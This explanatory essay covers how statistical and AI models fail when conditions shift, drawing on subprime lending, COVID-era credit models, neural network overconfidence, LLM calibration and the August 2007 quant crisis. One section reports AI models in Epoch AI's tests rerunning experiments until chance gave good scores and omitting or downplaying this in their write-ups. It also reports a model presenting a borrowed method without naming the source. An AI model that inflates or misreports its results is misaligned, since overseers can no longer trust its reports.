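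The effect can make a model look better than it is. If a lender charges 20% interest to everyone its model scores as risky, the higher payments will push some of them into default, and the model will seem right. In the mortgage market, the effect made models less accurate. Investors valued loans with models that used credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, so lenders had little reason to collect anything else, and the models' default estimates became too low. In the published version of their paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) make the stronger claim that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics even when unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower. Securitisation was the main cause, so this is only partly a case of performative prediction, but the choice of inputs did help determine which information lenders had reason to collect.

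Rajan and colleagues warn that adding more years of data can make a model's errors worse, because a longer history mixes loans made under different incentives. A more sophisticated model fitted to the same history does not help either. They recommend extra caution until enough loans from the new period have either defaulted or survived, and they admit that recognising the change as it happens is the hard part.

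The rating agencies do not seem to have recognised that the old model was underpredicting defaults. If they had, they would have required thicker cushions of lower-ranked tranches beneath the AAA ones in the pools where it underpredicted most. Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between underprediction and cushion thickness. S&P did raise its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%, but only in November 2007.

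### Unemployment without lost income

Between March and April 2020, US payroll employment fell by about 15%, nearly 16 times the previous record one-month drop. Real income rose by about 12% in the same month, as relief payments reached households. Credit models that include unemployment had estimated its effect using data from periods when people who lost their jobs usually lost income too.

The lender's logistic model put a typical borrower's risk of default at 2% when unemployment was 5%, and would put it at 13% if unemployment rose to 15%. But if relief payments cover the borrower's bills and the bank lets struggling borrowers skip a few instalments, the true risk might stay near 2%. In that case the model would predict more than six times as many defaults as occurred, the opposite error from the subprime models, which predicted too few.

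How much the relief actually lowered defaults is harder to establish. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, had monthly credit records on a million Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020, and sampled 20,000 a month. The outcome was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt in the next three months. They measured how far each month's data had moved from the starting pattern, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two patterns are identical and grows as they separate. It has the convenient property that

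KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x)

so the total shift divides exactly into an input shift and a relationship shift. The input shift grew from the beginning, as people's use of credit changed with the economy. From February 2020, whose outcomes fell in the first months of the pandemic, a larger share of the total came from the outcome and its link to the inputs. Maia Polo and colleagues speculate that longer payment terms and lower interest rates were responsible. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a divergence has no sign, so it cannot show whether borrowers had become safer or riskier.

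The size of a divergence is also a poor guide to the damage to a model. For the lender with 10,000 loans, the input shift had a KL divergence of 0.154 but left the forecast of total defaults correct, while the relationship shift had a divergence of only 0.018 and made the model miss 300 defaults. An alarm that responds to the total shift would go off for the harmless input shift before the damaging relationship shift.

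Recorded defaults on US mortgages, however, went up. In *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, Kündig and Sigrist (2025) used 538,942 loans from Freddie Mac, a company that buys and guarantees mortgages, to predict each year's defaults from 2008 to 2022 with five models fitted to earlier years. They found a one-year spike in defaults in 2020. But they counted a loan as in default once it was 90 days behind, which can also happen when a lender has agreed to pause payments, so some of those defaults were probably payment holidays. If so, the same relief could lower defaults under one definition and raise them under another, and what counted as a default changed in meaning as well as in its link to the inputs.

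All five models also became worse at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't in 2020. Kündig and Sigrist measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing scores 50%. The models averaged about 77% over the 15 years, and their scores stayed high through the 2008 crisis, when weak borrowers were still the ones more likely to default. In 2020 the scores dropped considerably for both simple and complex models, then recovered in the following years. Kündig and Sigrist attribute the drop to lockdowns causing defaults in a different way from both normal times and the financial crisis.

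### What banks reported, and what an airline measured

The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) summarises the widest evidence on banks' models in 2020, a survey of 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. In August 2020, around 35% of these banks reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models.

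The 35% is a share of banks, not of models, and banks could describe the effect only as small or large. The Bank notes that the answers do not show how important the affected models were to the banks' businesses. The survey also took place in August 2020, five months after the first UK lockdown, which was too early to see the full error of a model that predicts default over the next year. Banks could mostly have noticed trouble in models with quicker feedback, and the other 65% may have had nothing to report yet. Despite the reported problems, half of the banks said the pandemic had made machine learning and data science more important to them, and none expected it to reduce that importance.

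Fraud models, which get quick feedback, are an obvious candidate for this kind of failure because many honest people changed their spending habits within a few weeks in spring 2020. Someone who had always bought groceries in person and suddenly placed several large online orders would look much like a thief with a stolen card number. Banks rarely publish the error rates of their fraud models, so it is difficult to say how often the models made this mistake.

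An airline used a model to predict whether a customer would buy an optional extra with a ticket, and used the predictions to help set prices. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model's AUC fell from 75% in training to 50% in use, which is no better than guessing at random. The model had passed extensive checks, but only on data from March to December 2019, before the pandemic.

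Garg and colleagues traced the change to customers booking closer to departure, travelling alone, and buying one-way tickets more often. These are input shifts, but the probability of buying an extra also changed among customers with the same booking details, which is a relationship shift. A method that looked for unusual bookings could find the input shift without new sales records, while the method for finding the relationship shift needed data from March to August 2020 before it could analyse September. A fraud team would face the same delay, although complaints from customers with blocked cards would shorten it.

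A mistaken fraud alert has different consequences from a badly priced extra, and the airline's 25-point drop does not show how large the drop would be at a bank.

### Learning too much from a strange year

When the relationship between data and outcome changes, refitting the model on recent data works if the new relationship lasts. If the change is temporary, the refitted model will be wrong when conditions return to normal.

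For each year, Kündig and Sigrist simulated the losses on the whole portfolio 100,000 times and took the 99% figure, the loss that only one simulation in a hundred exceeded. With the 2020 spike in their data, all five of their models gave very high 99% figures for 2021, but defaults returned to normal levels that year. Banks that distrusted a model's figures during the pandemic could add an overlay, but the overlay had to rely on someone's judgement about how long the strange conditions would last.

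The overestimate was worst in the two models with a component for hidden risk that varies over time as well as by place. Such a component lets a bad year raise the forecast for the next one. A simpler rule shows the trade-off:

forecast = w × last year's default rate + (1 − w) × long-run average

Suppose the long-run average is 1% and last year's rate was 4%. If w, the weight on last year's rate, is 0.7, the forecast is 3.1%, which is good if the crisis continues but about three times the actual rate if it ends. Lowering w to 0.1 gives a forecast of 1.3%, which is far too low unless the crisis ends. The financial crisis lasted for years and the 2020 spike lasted one, so no single value of w would have suited both. Over the full 15 years, the tree-based model with the time-varying component produced the most accurate 99% figures despite its mistake in 2021, but the version without that component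 predicted average losses better.

Kündig and Sigrist's estimates show that the model adjusted after the event. When data from 2020 was included, the estimated variance of the hidden risk rose from 0.45 to 1.13. A year later, when the data also covered the return to normal, the estimate of how long such risk persists fell from 2.58 to 1.08. The lower estimate implies that bad years can pass quickly, which may not hold in the next crisis.

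Economic forecasters had an even more extreme version of the problem. Their standard tool is the vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predict each figure, such as unemployment or output, from recent values of all the figures. Forecasters usually fit it by minimising the sum of squared errors. An error 16 times the previous worst therefore counts 256 times as much, and a few months of 2020 can outweigh decades of ordinary ones. *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020) describes how this happened to a model that Schorfheide and Song had built in 2015. The extreme data shifted the model's coefficients and its forecasts were poor, but the forecasts improved when they estimated the coefficients only on data up to 2019.

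Simply leaving out the pandemic has a cost, however. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, accept that it may do for estimating the coefficients. For forecasting they call it inappropriate, because a model that has never seen such months will give too narrow a range for the future. (Their 2020 version had it that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty"; in the abstract of the Lenza and Primiceri (2022) version, it "may underestimate uncertainty".)

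One remedy is to keep the pandemic months in the data but treat their shocks as larger than usual. Each month's shock is written as s × e, where e is a shock of ordinary size and s is a scale factor. In normal months s is 1, and for the pandemic months it is estimated from the data. Fitting then divides each error by s. Without this step, a month with s = 16 would count 256 times too much, because fitting squares the errors. The coefficients stay close to their old values, while the forecasts can still allow for unusually large shocks. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) examines another option, adding a variable for Covid itself to capture the swings due to the pandemic.

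Both remedies depend on a person recognising that March 2020 was the start of an abnormal period. That was easy with a pandemic but would have been much harder with subprime lending, where the change took several years and the right response was to discard the old relationship and keep the new one. Lenza and Primiceri's method assumes that the ordinary relationships between the figures survived the shock. Where they did not, giving less weight to the new data would leave the model relying on outdated relationships.

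### Upstart's model in 2025

Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers for banks and other lenders, has built its business on responding quickly to economic change. More than 90% of its loans go through without human involvement on its side. In the third quarter of 2025, its models approved fewer people and set higher rates after an index the company uses to track economic risk rose slightly in July and August. The index then fell back.

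On the results call that November, Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, said he thought the model was "maybe overreacting" (Upstart, *UPST Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). He also said that the system was behaving as designed. Upstart (2025) used nearly the same words in its press release, which does not mention overreaction. The two statements are compatible, since a company can design a model to react quickly and then find that it reacts too much.

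The share of Upstart's loan enquiries that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, even though applications rose by more than 30% to their highest level in over three years. A change in how Upstart counts home loan enquiries accounts for less than half a percentage point of the fall. Fee revenue was about 6% below the company's expectations. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, attributed the model's behaviour partly to real economic volatility and partly to the model's design and chance variation in a limited sample of loans. He expected changes to the calibration method to halve the unwanted monthly swings.

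Girouard argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts. This is probably right for the lenders who fund the loans, because a missed loan costs them less than a default. But Upstart loses fees when loans don't go ahead, and the caution also hurt borrowers who were turned away or charged more. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports a 14.8% fall in the share price, and an analyst at Jefferies found the explanation confusing. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports that an investor later sued, alleging that the company's Model 22 was too conservative.

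It is also hard to know whether the model overreacted. The extra risk may have been real even though the index later fell back, just as a forecast of a 40% chance of rain can be right even if the afternoon stays dry. The best test would be how the rejected applicants would have repaid, but Upstart has no repayment records for loans it never arranged.

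## Whether AI systems notice that conditions are new

The lender's logistic model gives more certain predictions as unemployment moves further outside its data. It puts a typical borrower's risk of default at 5.3% when unemployment is 10%, 75% when it is 30%, and 99.4% when it is 50%. The lender has no records from such an economy, so the predictions should become less certain there. Neural networks, the much larger formulas behind most modern AI, can have the same fault.

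### Why certainty can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a common type of network. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and passes the sum on if it is positive or passes on zero if it isn't. If the network's job is to sort inputs into categories, its last layer gives each category a score f, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

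P(category k) = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + …)

With two categories this is the lender's formula again, and z is the difference between the two scores.

The proof takes almost any input, multiplies all its numbers by α, and lets α grow, which moves the input along a straight line. Units switch on and off at first, but while the same units stay on, the network is a single linear formula. There are finitely many on-off patterns, and each covers a convex region, which a straight line can't re-enter after leaving. The line must therefore end up in a region that it never leaves. Every score then changes at a constant rate, so unless two categories' scores change at exactly the same rate, one category pulls ahead by a gap that grows in proportion to α. With two categories and a gap of 0.5 × α, the leading category has a probability of 73% at α = 2 and 99.995% at α = 20.

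Temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant, which doesn't help here because the gap still grows without limit. A radial basis function network avoids the problem because its scores depend on how close an input is to the training examples, and they fade with distance until every category is about equally likely. Hein and colleagues also trained image classifiers to give low-confidence predictions on random noise, which lowered their confidence on unrelated images too. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra category can prevent this overconfidence, because that category dominates the others far from the data.

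Hein and colleagues point out that the original theorem does not directly cover images, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and a pixel's brightness is bounded. A language model reads fragments of text from a fixed list, so there is nothing to multiply by α. The proof therefore explains the lender's model better than a chatbot, and whether chatbots are overconfident has to be measured.

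### Calibration under milder shifts

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first large tests of calibration on shifted data. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 60 of 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 20 percentage points and zero, so the ECE is 0.10.

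"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested image classifiers trained on ordinary pictures. The tests used 80 distorted versions of the pictures, covering 16 types of distortion at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, regardless of the method used to estimate uncertainty. Good calibration on ordinary pictures did not usually carry over to distorted ones.

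Ovadia and colleagues' advertising data resemble a bank's records more closely. The task was to predict clicks from 13 numerical and 26 categorical inputs, using 37 million examples. The researchers created a shift by replacing some of the categories at random. On the shifted data, a model with temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than the same model without it. Correcting a lending model's probabilities using held-back loans from the same good years is much like temperature scaling, and it may do harm when conditions change.

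Ensembles did best on most of the tests. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks (ten here, though five gave most of the benefit) that start from different random weights and train on the same data. The networks tend to give different predictions for unfamiliar inputs, which makes their average less confident. Danielsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in financial risk models, whose estimates are close in calm periods but diverge in distress. But ensembles also got worse as the shift grew. Doubling the width of a single network did not improve results at medium or heavy shift, which is some evidence that size alone would not solve the problem. However, all of these networks were tiny by current standards and could only sort inputs into a fixed set of categories.

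### Three ways to measure a language model's confidence

A language model produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text, or token. On a multiple-choice question, its confidence in an answer is the probability of the token A, B, C or D. This works less well on an open question, because a low probability may only mean that the same answer can be phrased in many ways. A researcher can instead ask the model how confident it is, but training shapes that statement like any other text. A third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

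*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives examples that show both the use and the limits of checking whether a model's repeated answers agree. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, so the disagreement was a useful warning. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. The correct answer is 1, so the partial agreement would have been misleading.

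Language models are often well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. The penalty in this stage is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that followed. If the model consistently gave too much probability to some large group of statements, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at this stage and less so after reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards good answers. The argument only covers text like the training data, and the lender's model was also well calibrated on borrowers like the lender's earlier ones.

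Good calibration doesn't prevent false statements either. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound draws on Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen only once estimates the chance that the next one will be entirely new. Such an estimate would be very useful to a bank, but it assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and that assumption failed in 2007.

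### Why training can reward a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. Under such a rule, Bank A's analysts, who declined to forecast losses without data on falling prices, would have scored no better than S&P did with its forecast of 5.82%.

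The alternative they propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a mistake costs nine points. Answering at 80% confidence then loses one point on average, and answering at 95% gains half a point.

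Human preferences may add to the problem. Developers often train a second model to predict which answers people will rate highly, then use its scores as rewards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters' preference for confident, fluent answers can carry over into those rewards. Both arguments show that an incentive exists, but neither measures how much of a given model's overconfidence comes from it. Developers can also counteract the incentive, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that later training has reduced many kinds of false statement. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, had early access to Anthropic's newest model and judged that its remaining weaknesses were ["no longer about simple errors or hallucinations"].

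Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, adds that this makes the weaknesses harder to describe.

### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions are a better test than trivia, because a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training ended. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh, a version of GPT-5.2 set to reason at length.

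The study also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. About 40% of the events happened, so someone who forecast 40% every time would score 0.24. The skill score is 1 − Brier/0.24, which is positive only for forecasters with a Brier score below 0.24. The models' Brier scores below are calculated from their published skill scores.

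| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always says 40% | 0.240 | 0 |
| Always says 50% | 0.250 | −0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.226 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 0.432 | −0.799 |

Every model except Claude Opus 4.5 had a negative skill score. This comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knew the 40% figure in advance, but always predicting 50% would have done almost as well. GPT-5.2-XHigh was about as accurate as the other models at picking the likelier outcome, so its poor score came mainly from giving extreme probabilities. The study concludes that extended reasoning hurts calibration, but this is hard to establish by comparing models from different companies, which differ in many other ways. The models are also a year old, and newer ones may do better.

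### Research tasks that were new to the models

The research group Epoch AI tested newer models on a task it chose because they hadn't seen the answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, and no internet access, to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with those of SDPO, a method from a recent human-written paper. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved about 15% of SDPO's gains, after adjusting for slower training, and seems to have come from techniques it already had access to.

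Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good score, and their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye don't settle whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whichever it was, it is closer to what happened at UBS, where mortgage analysts had published the warning and the bank bought the CDOs anyway. It differs from a credit model's confident error because the credit model contains no record of its own unreliability.

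In another of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra more plainly failed to notice that something was wrong. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had it run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The AI systems generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement. In November, Epoch reported that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard it expects of its staff (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

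### New mathematics, and what a checker adds

In the same month, AI solved a mathematical problem that people had failed to solve for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had one algorithm whose running time was very nearly proportional to the size of the network, and another whose running time was exactly proportional but which relied on random choices. The new algorithm's running time is exactly proportional without randomness. Its three human authors wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own work was to verify and simplify them.

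Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, including versions that a computer had checked line by line. As far as Aaronson has understood them, both end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Reusing an old idea doesn't rule out a new result, so Sol's apparent reliance on existing techniques in the SDPO task is weaker evidence against it than it might seem. The newsletter Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player must work out by playing.

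These achievements show that current systems can solve problems nobody has solved before. They are much weaker evidence about whether the systems know when they are wrong. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt and is fully confident every time. After 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of having found at least one. Its terrible calibration hardly matters, because a checker can discard the failures. A lender can't do the same with 300 loans, because it has to lend the money before it learns which loans are bad.

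This suggests that AI does better in new territory when someone can check its answers at once. The contrast between coding and judgement in Epoch's tests fits that explanation, and so does a recent dispute in physics, where no program can verify a theory of gravity. A Stanford physicist credited GPT-6 Astra in a paper that claimed to have a quantum theory of gravity, and Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, objected that it sidesteps or assumes away the main problems. (The physicist, of course, also believed the paper.)

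However, quick feedback isn't enough. In the SDPO task, the models could score their methods as they worked, but they still made little progress. The scores were noisy, so repeating an experiment could produce a false success, whereas repeating a failed proof cannot make it pass. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes another case, from July, before GPT-6 Astra, in which models played a complex board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience. An exact check seems to matter more than a fast one, and credit forecasts get neither. A default may take a year to appear, and one default among borrowers rated at 2% is almost no evidence of whether 2% was right.

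### What counts as new to a language model

The lender could easily see that 10% unemployment was out of distribution, because unemployment had stayed between 4% and 6% in every year of its records. A language model's training data have no such range. Almost any long question is a sequence of words that nobody has written before, so new wording is too common to be a useful warning. A question about an unprecedented bank run may also resemble hundreds of accounts of earlier bank runs.

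Even a specific failure can be hard to classify. Kalai and colleagues consider whether the letter-counting mistake arose because such questions were rare in the training data. They think a poor model is the more likely cause, because DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, counts the letters correctly. Two models trained on similar data can therefore differ in whether they answer a question correctly.

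A task can also stop being new when later models train on its solution. By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, developers had released models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and got the highest score with a partial reimplementation, without mentioning where the method came from. The task now tested memory and execution. Fresh forecasting questions avoid this problem, but they often ask about familiar kinds of events. The winner of next month's election is unknown, but the link between polls and results may be the same as before. Such a question tests calibration, but not whether a system notices when that link changes.

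When a language model reads a description of new conditions, it may not treat the description as true. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, a LessWrong post, describes a user who showed Fable a list of the problems that OpenAI's AI had solved and asked what process had produced the list. Fable's top suggestion was that it came from a fictional scenario about superhuman AI mathematics. One commentator attributed this to models learning from years of text about much weaker chatbots. This is only an anecdote, but the error resembles that of Lehman's analysts, who could describe a meltdown but gave it a 5% chance.

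One way to test whether AI systems notice new conditions would be to repeat what Gerardi and colleagues did with default models, which they fitted to data up to 2004 and whose forecasts for the crisis they then checked. Today's language models were trained on text about the crisis, so asking them to forecast it would mostly test their memory. A developer would have to train a model only on text from before the crisis, and the results might not apply to systems trained on far more text. Questions about events after a model's training data ends avoid this problem, but they will include a financial crisis only if one happens.

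## How similar models and positions made many institutions fail together

A faulty credit model at one bank mostly harms that bank. In 2007 the losses spread much further, for two reasons. Many institutions shared a wrong belief, such as that US house prices would not fall everywhere at once. Others held the same investments, so when one had to sell, prices moved against the rest. Better data might correct a wrong belief, but it would do little to protect a fund with sound beliefs when another institution suddenly has to sell the same investments.

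### What ten similar models are worth

Models often share errors because they share data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a small group of well-qualified people who happen to be missing from a dataset. ("Monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike.) Suppose such people make up one in 1,000 borrowers, and ten lenders each fit a model to 1,000 records. If all ten use the same records, the chance that the group is missing from every model's data is 37%. If each lender collects its own records, that chance falls to 0.37 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 22,000.

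Fitting ten different models to the shared records would not fill this gap, because the records contain no evidence about the group. Cohen and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from errors caused by random choices during fitting, which refitting the model may avoid. The ensembles that Ovadia and colleagues tested could reduce errors from random choices but not errors from missing evidence, because all their networks trained on the same data.

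Separate records help only if at least one institution's records include the cases the others lack. In 2006, no subprime lender's records included a nationwide fall in house prices.

Most models are only partly alike. Let N models each have errors with variance σ² (the square of the typical error), and let ρ be the error correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always miss by the same amount in the same direction. To find the variance of their average error, pair every model's error with every other's, and with itself. The N self-pairings contribute σ² each and the other N(N − 1) contribute ρσ² each. Dividing the total by N² gives

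variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero and leaves the second unchanged. With n independent models the variance would be σ²/n, so setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the N correlated ones are worth:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

However many models there are, n never exceeds 1/ρ. *RoPoLL* (2026) derives this ceiling for panels of AI judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown the general idea in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, where a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies the formula for n to language models that grade answers, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges provide only two effective votes.

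Suppose ten banks forecast the loss rate on the same mortgages, each with a typical error of 2 percentage points. An analyst averages the forecasts and wants to know how far off the average might be. She treats the banks as independent, so she measures how much their forecasts differ from one another and divides by the square root of ten.

| Error correlation | Typical error of the average | Error the analyst calculates | Independent forecasts the ten are worth |
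| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.63 points | 0.63 points | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.06 points | 0.57 points | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.48 points | 0.45 points | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.91 points | 0.20 points | 1.1 |

As the banks' errors become more correlated, their average estimate becomes less accurate, but the analyst becomes more confident in it because banks that make the same mistake also agree with each other. At a correlation of 0.5, asking 1,000 banks instead of ten would reduce the typical error only from 1.48 points to 1.41.

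The formula assumes that every pair of models has the same correlation, which is rarely true. It also covers only the models' predictions, and once institutions trade on those predictions, their trades change the prices they are trying to predict.

### The week of 6 August 2007

The hedge funds that lost so much that week do not publish their trades. Khandani and Lo therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general type and calculated what it would have earned. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. (To short a share is to borrow and sell it, hoping to buy it back more cheaply.) With N shares, the weight on each one is

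weight = −(yesterday's return − average return of all shares yesterday) / N

If the average share rose 1% yesterday, the strategy buys a share that fell 2% and shorts an equal amount of one that rose 4%. It always buys and shorts equal amounts overall, so a general rise or fall in the market should have little effect. The strategy makes money when yesterday's moves partly reverse, as they usually do, and loses money when prices keep moving the same way for days. A large, hurried sale moves prices in this persistent way, so the strategy's losses can be used to detect one.

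The table shows its returns alongside those of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Leverage of 8:1 means that the fund's bought and shorted positions add up to eight times its capital. The plain version already has $1 bought and $1 shorted for every $1 of capital, which is leverage of 2:1, so returns at 8:1 are four times as large.

| August 2007 | Simulated strategy | Same strategy at 8:1 | S&P 500 |
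| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The plain strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its daily swings in 2006. Newspapers reported real losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far at some of the most consistently profitable funds of this type. On Tuesday and Wednesday, other kinds of hedge funds reported no major losses and the stock market rose.

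Khandani and Lo suspect that a large fund or bank trading desk closed a portfolio of this kind in a hurry. It would have sold the shares it had bought, pushing their prices down, and bought back the shares it had shorted, pushing their prices up. Any other fund with the same positions would have lost money on both sets of shares.

Several details fit this explanation. The rising market makes it unlikely that big ordinary investors were selling on the Tuesday and Wednesday. The simulated losses were worst among some groups of mid-sized companies, where these funds would have done most of their trading because the smallest shares are hard to trade in bulk and the largest offered little profit. Friday's rebound is probably the best evidence. If the strategy had stopped working, or investors had learned something bad about the companies, there would have been no reason for prices to recover so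 quickly.

The reason for the sale is much less certain. Firms finish valuing their July holdings in early August, so a firm with both mortgages and shares may have just discovered how much it had lost on the mortgages and sold shares because they were far easier to sell. If this is right, subprime losses spread to funds that owned no mortgages. Khandani and Lo say it is also possible that several managers chose to borrow less without realising how many others held the same shares.

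### Why overlap mattered more than the algorithms

Khandani and Lo describe a thought experiment in which several large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. No sound theory of investing supports this strategy. But if one fund closes its positions quickly, the others lose money, by an amount that depends on the size and speed of the sale. Khandani and Lo argue that investors can therefore learn very little about whether a fund's method was any good from its losses in a week of such selling.

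In their account, the losses "had less to do with a breakdown of any specific quantitative algorithms" than with overlapping portfolios. Similar methods produced the overlap, because managers searched the same price histories, found the same patterns and often used the same commercial portfolio-building software. Funds run by human stock-pickers who favoured the same sorts of company could suffer too.

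Khandani and Lo find one fault in the models. The funds' risk calculations treated price swings as external, unaffected by the funds' own trading. A strategy is riskier than its price history suggests if it is popular enough to move the market when its followers sell, and the funds' price history contained no such sale.

### How borrowing turned losses into sales

Competition had been reducing the profits from this kind of trading for years. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, before trading costs. It would have needed leverage of almost 8:1 in 2006 to earn as much as it had with 2:1 in 1998. Khandani and Lo put the usual range among real funds at 4:1 to 10:1.

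A fund with $25 million of capital that has bought $100 million of shares and shorted another $100 million has a ratio of positions to capital of 8:1. If it loses $5 million, its remaining $20 million supports only $160 million of positions at that ratio, so it has to close $40 million, a fifth of the total. After the same loss, a fund with the same positions and $100 million of capital would need to close only $10 million to stay at 2:1. The first fund's trades move prices against others with similar positions, and some of them then have to close positions too.

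The same strategy's profits suffered little or no effect in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and Long-Term Capital Management, a huge and heavily indebted hedge fund, nearly collapsed. Khandani and Lo suggest this was because fewer firms then traded both bonds and shares, less money followed such strategies, and the funds borrowed less. The method was the same in both crises, which supports their view that crowding and debt caused the later losses.

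After Wednesday's losses, many funds cut their positions, either by choice or because they had reached limits set by their lenders. Khandani and Lo call this "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". So many funds cut at once that they probably caused much of Thursday's loss, and they then had less invested when prices recovered. The simulated returns at 8:1 show the cost to a single fund:

| What the fund did | Result for the week, as a share of starting capital |
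| --- | --- |
| Kept all its positions | −1.7% |
| Halved them before Thursday | −7.8% |
| Halved them after Thursday | −13.6% |
| Closed them all on Thursday evening | −25.4% |

Keeping everything looks like the best choice only because the table ends on Friday. By Thursday evening, the fund that did so held positions worth nearly 11 times its remaining capital, a level few lenders would have been comfortable with. If the selling had continued for another week, the choice in the bottom row might have been the best.

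### Buyers who were free to leave

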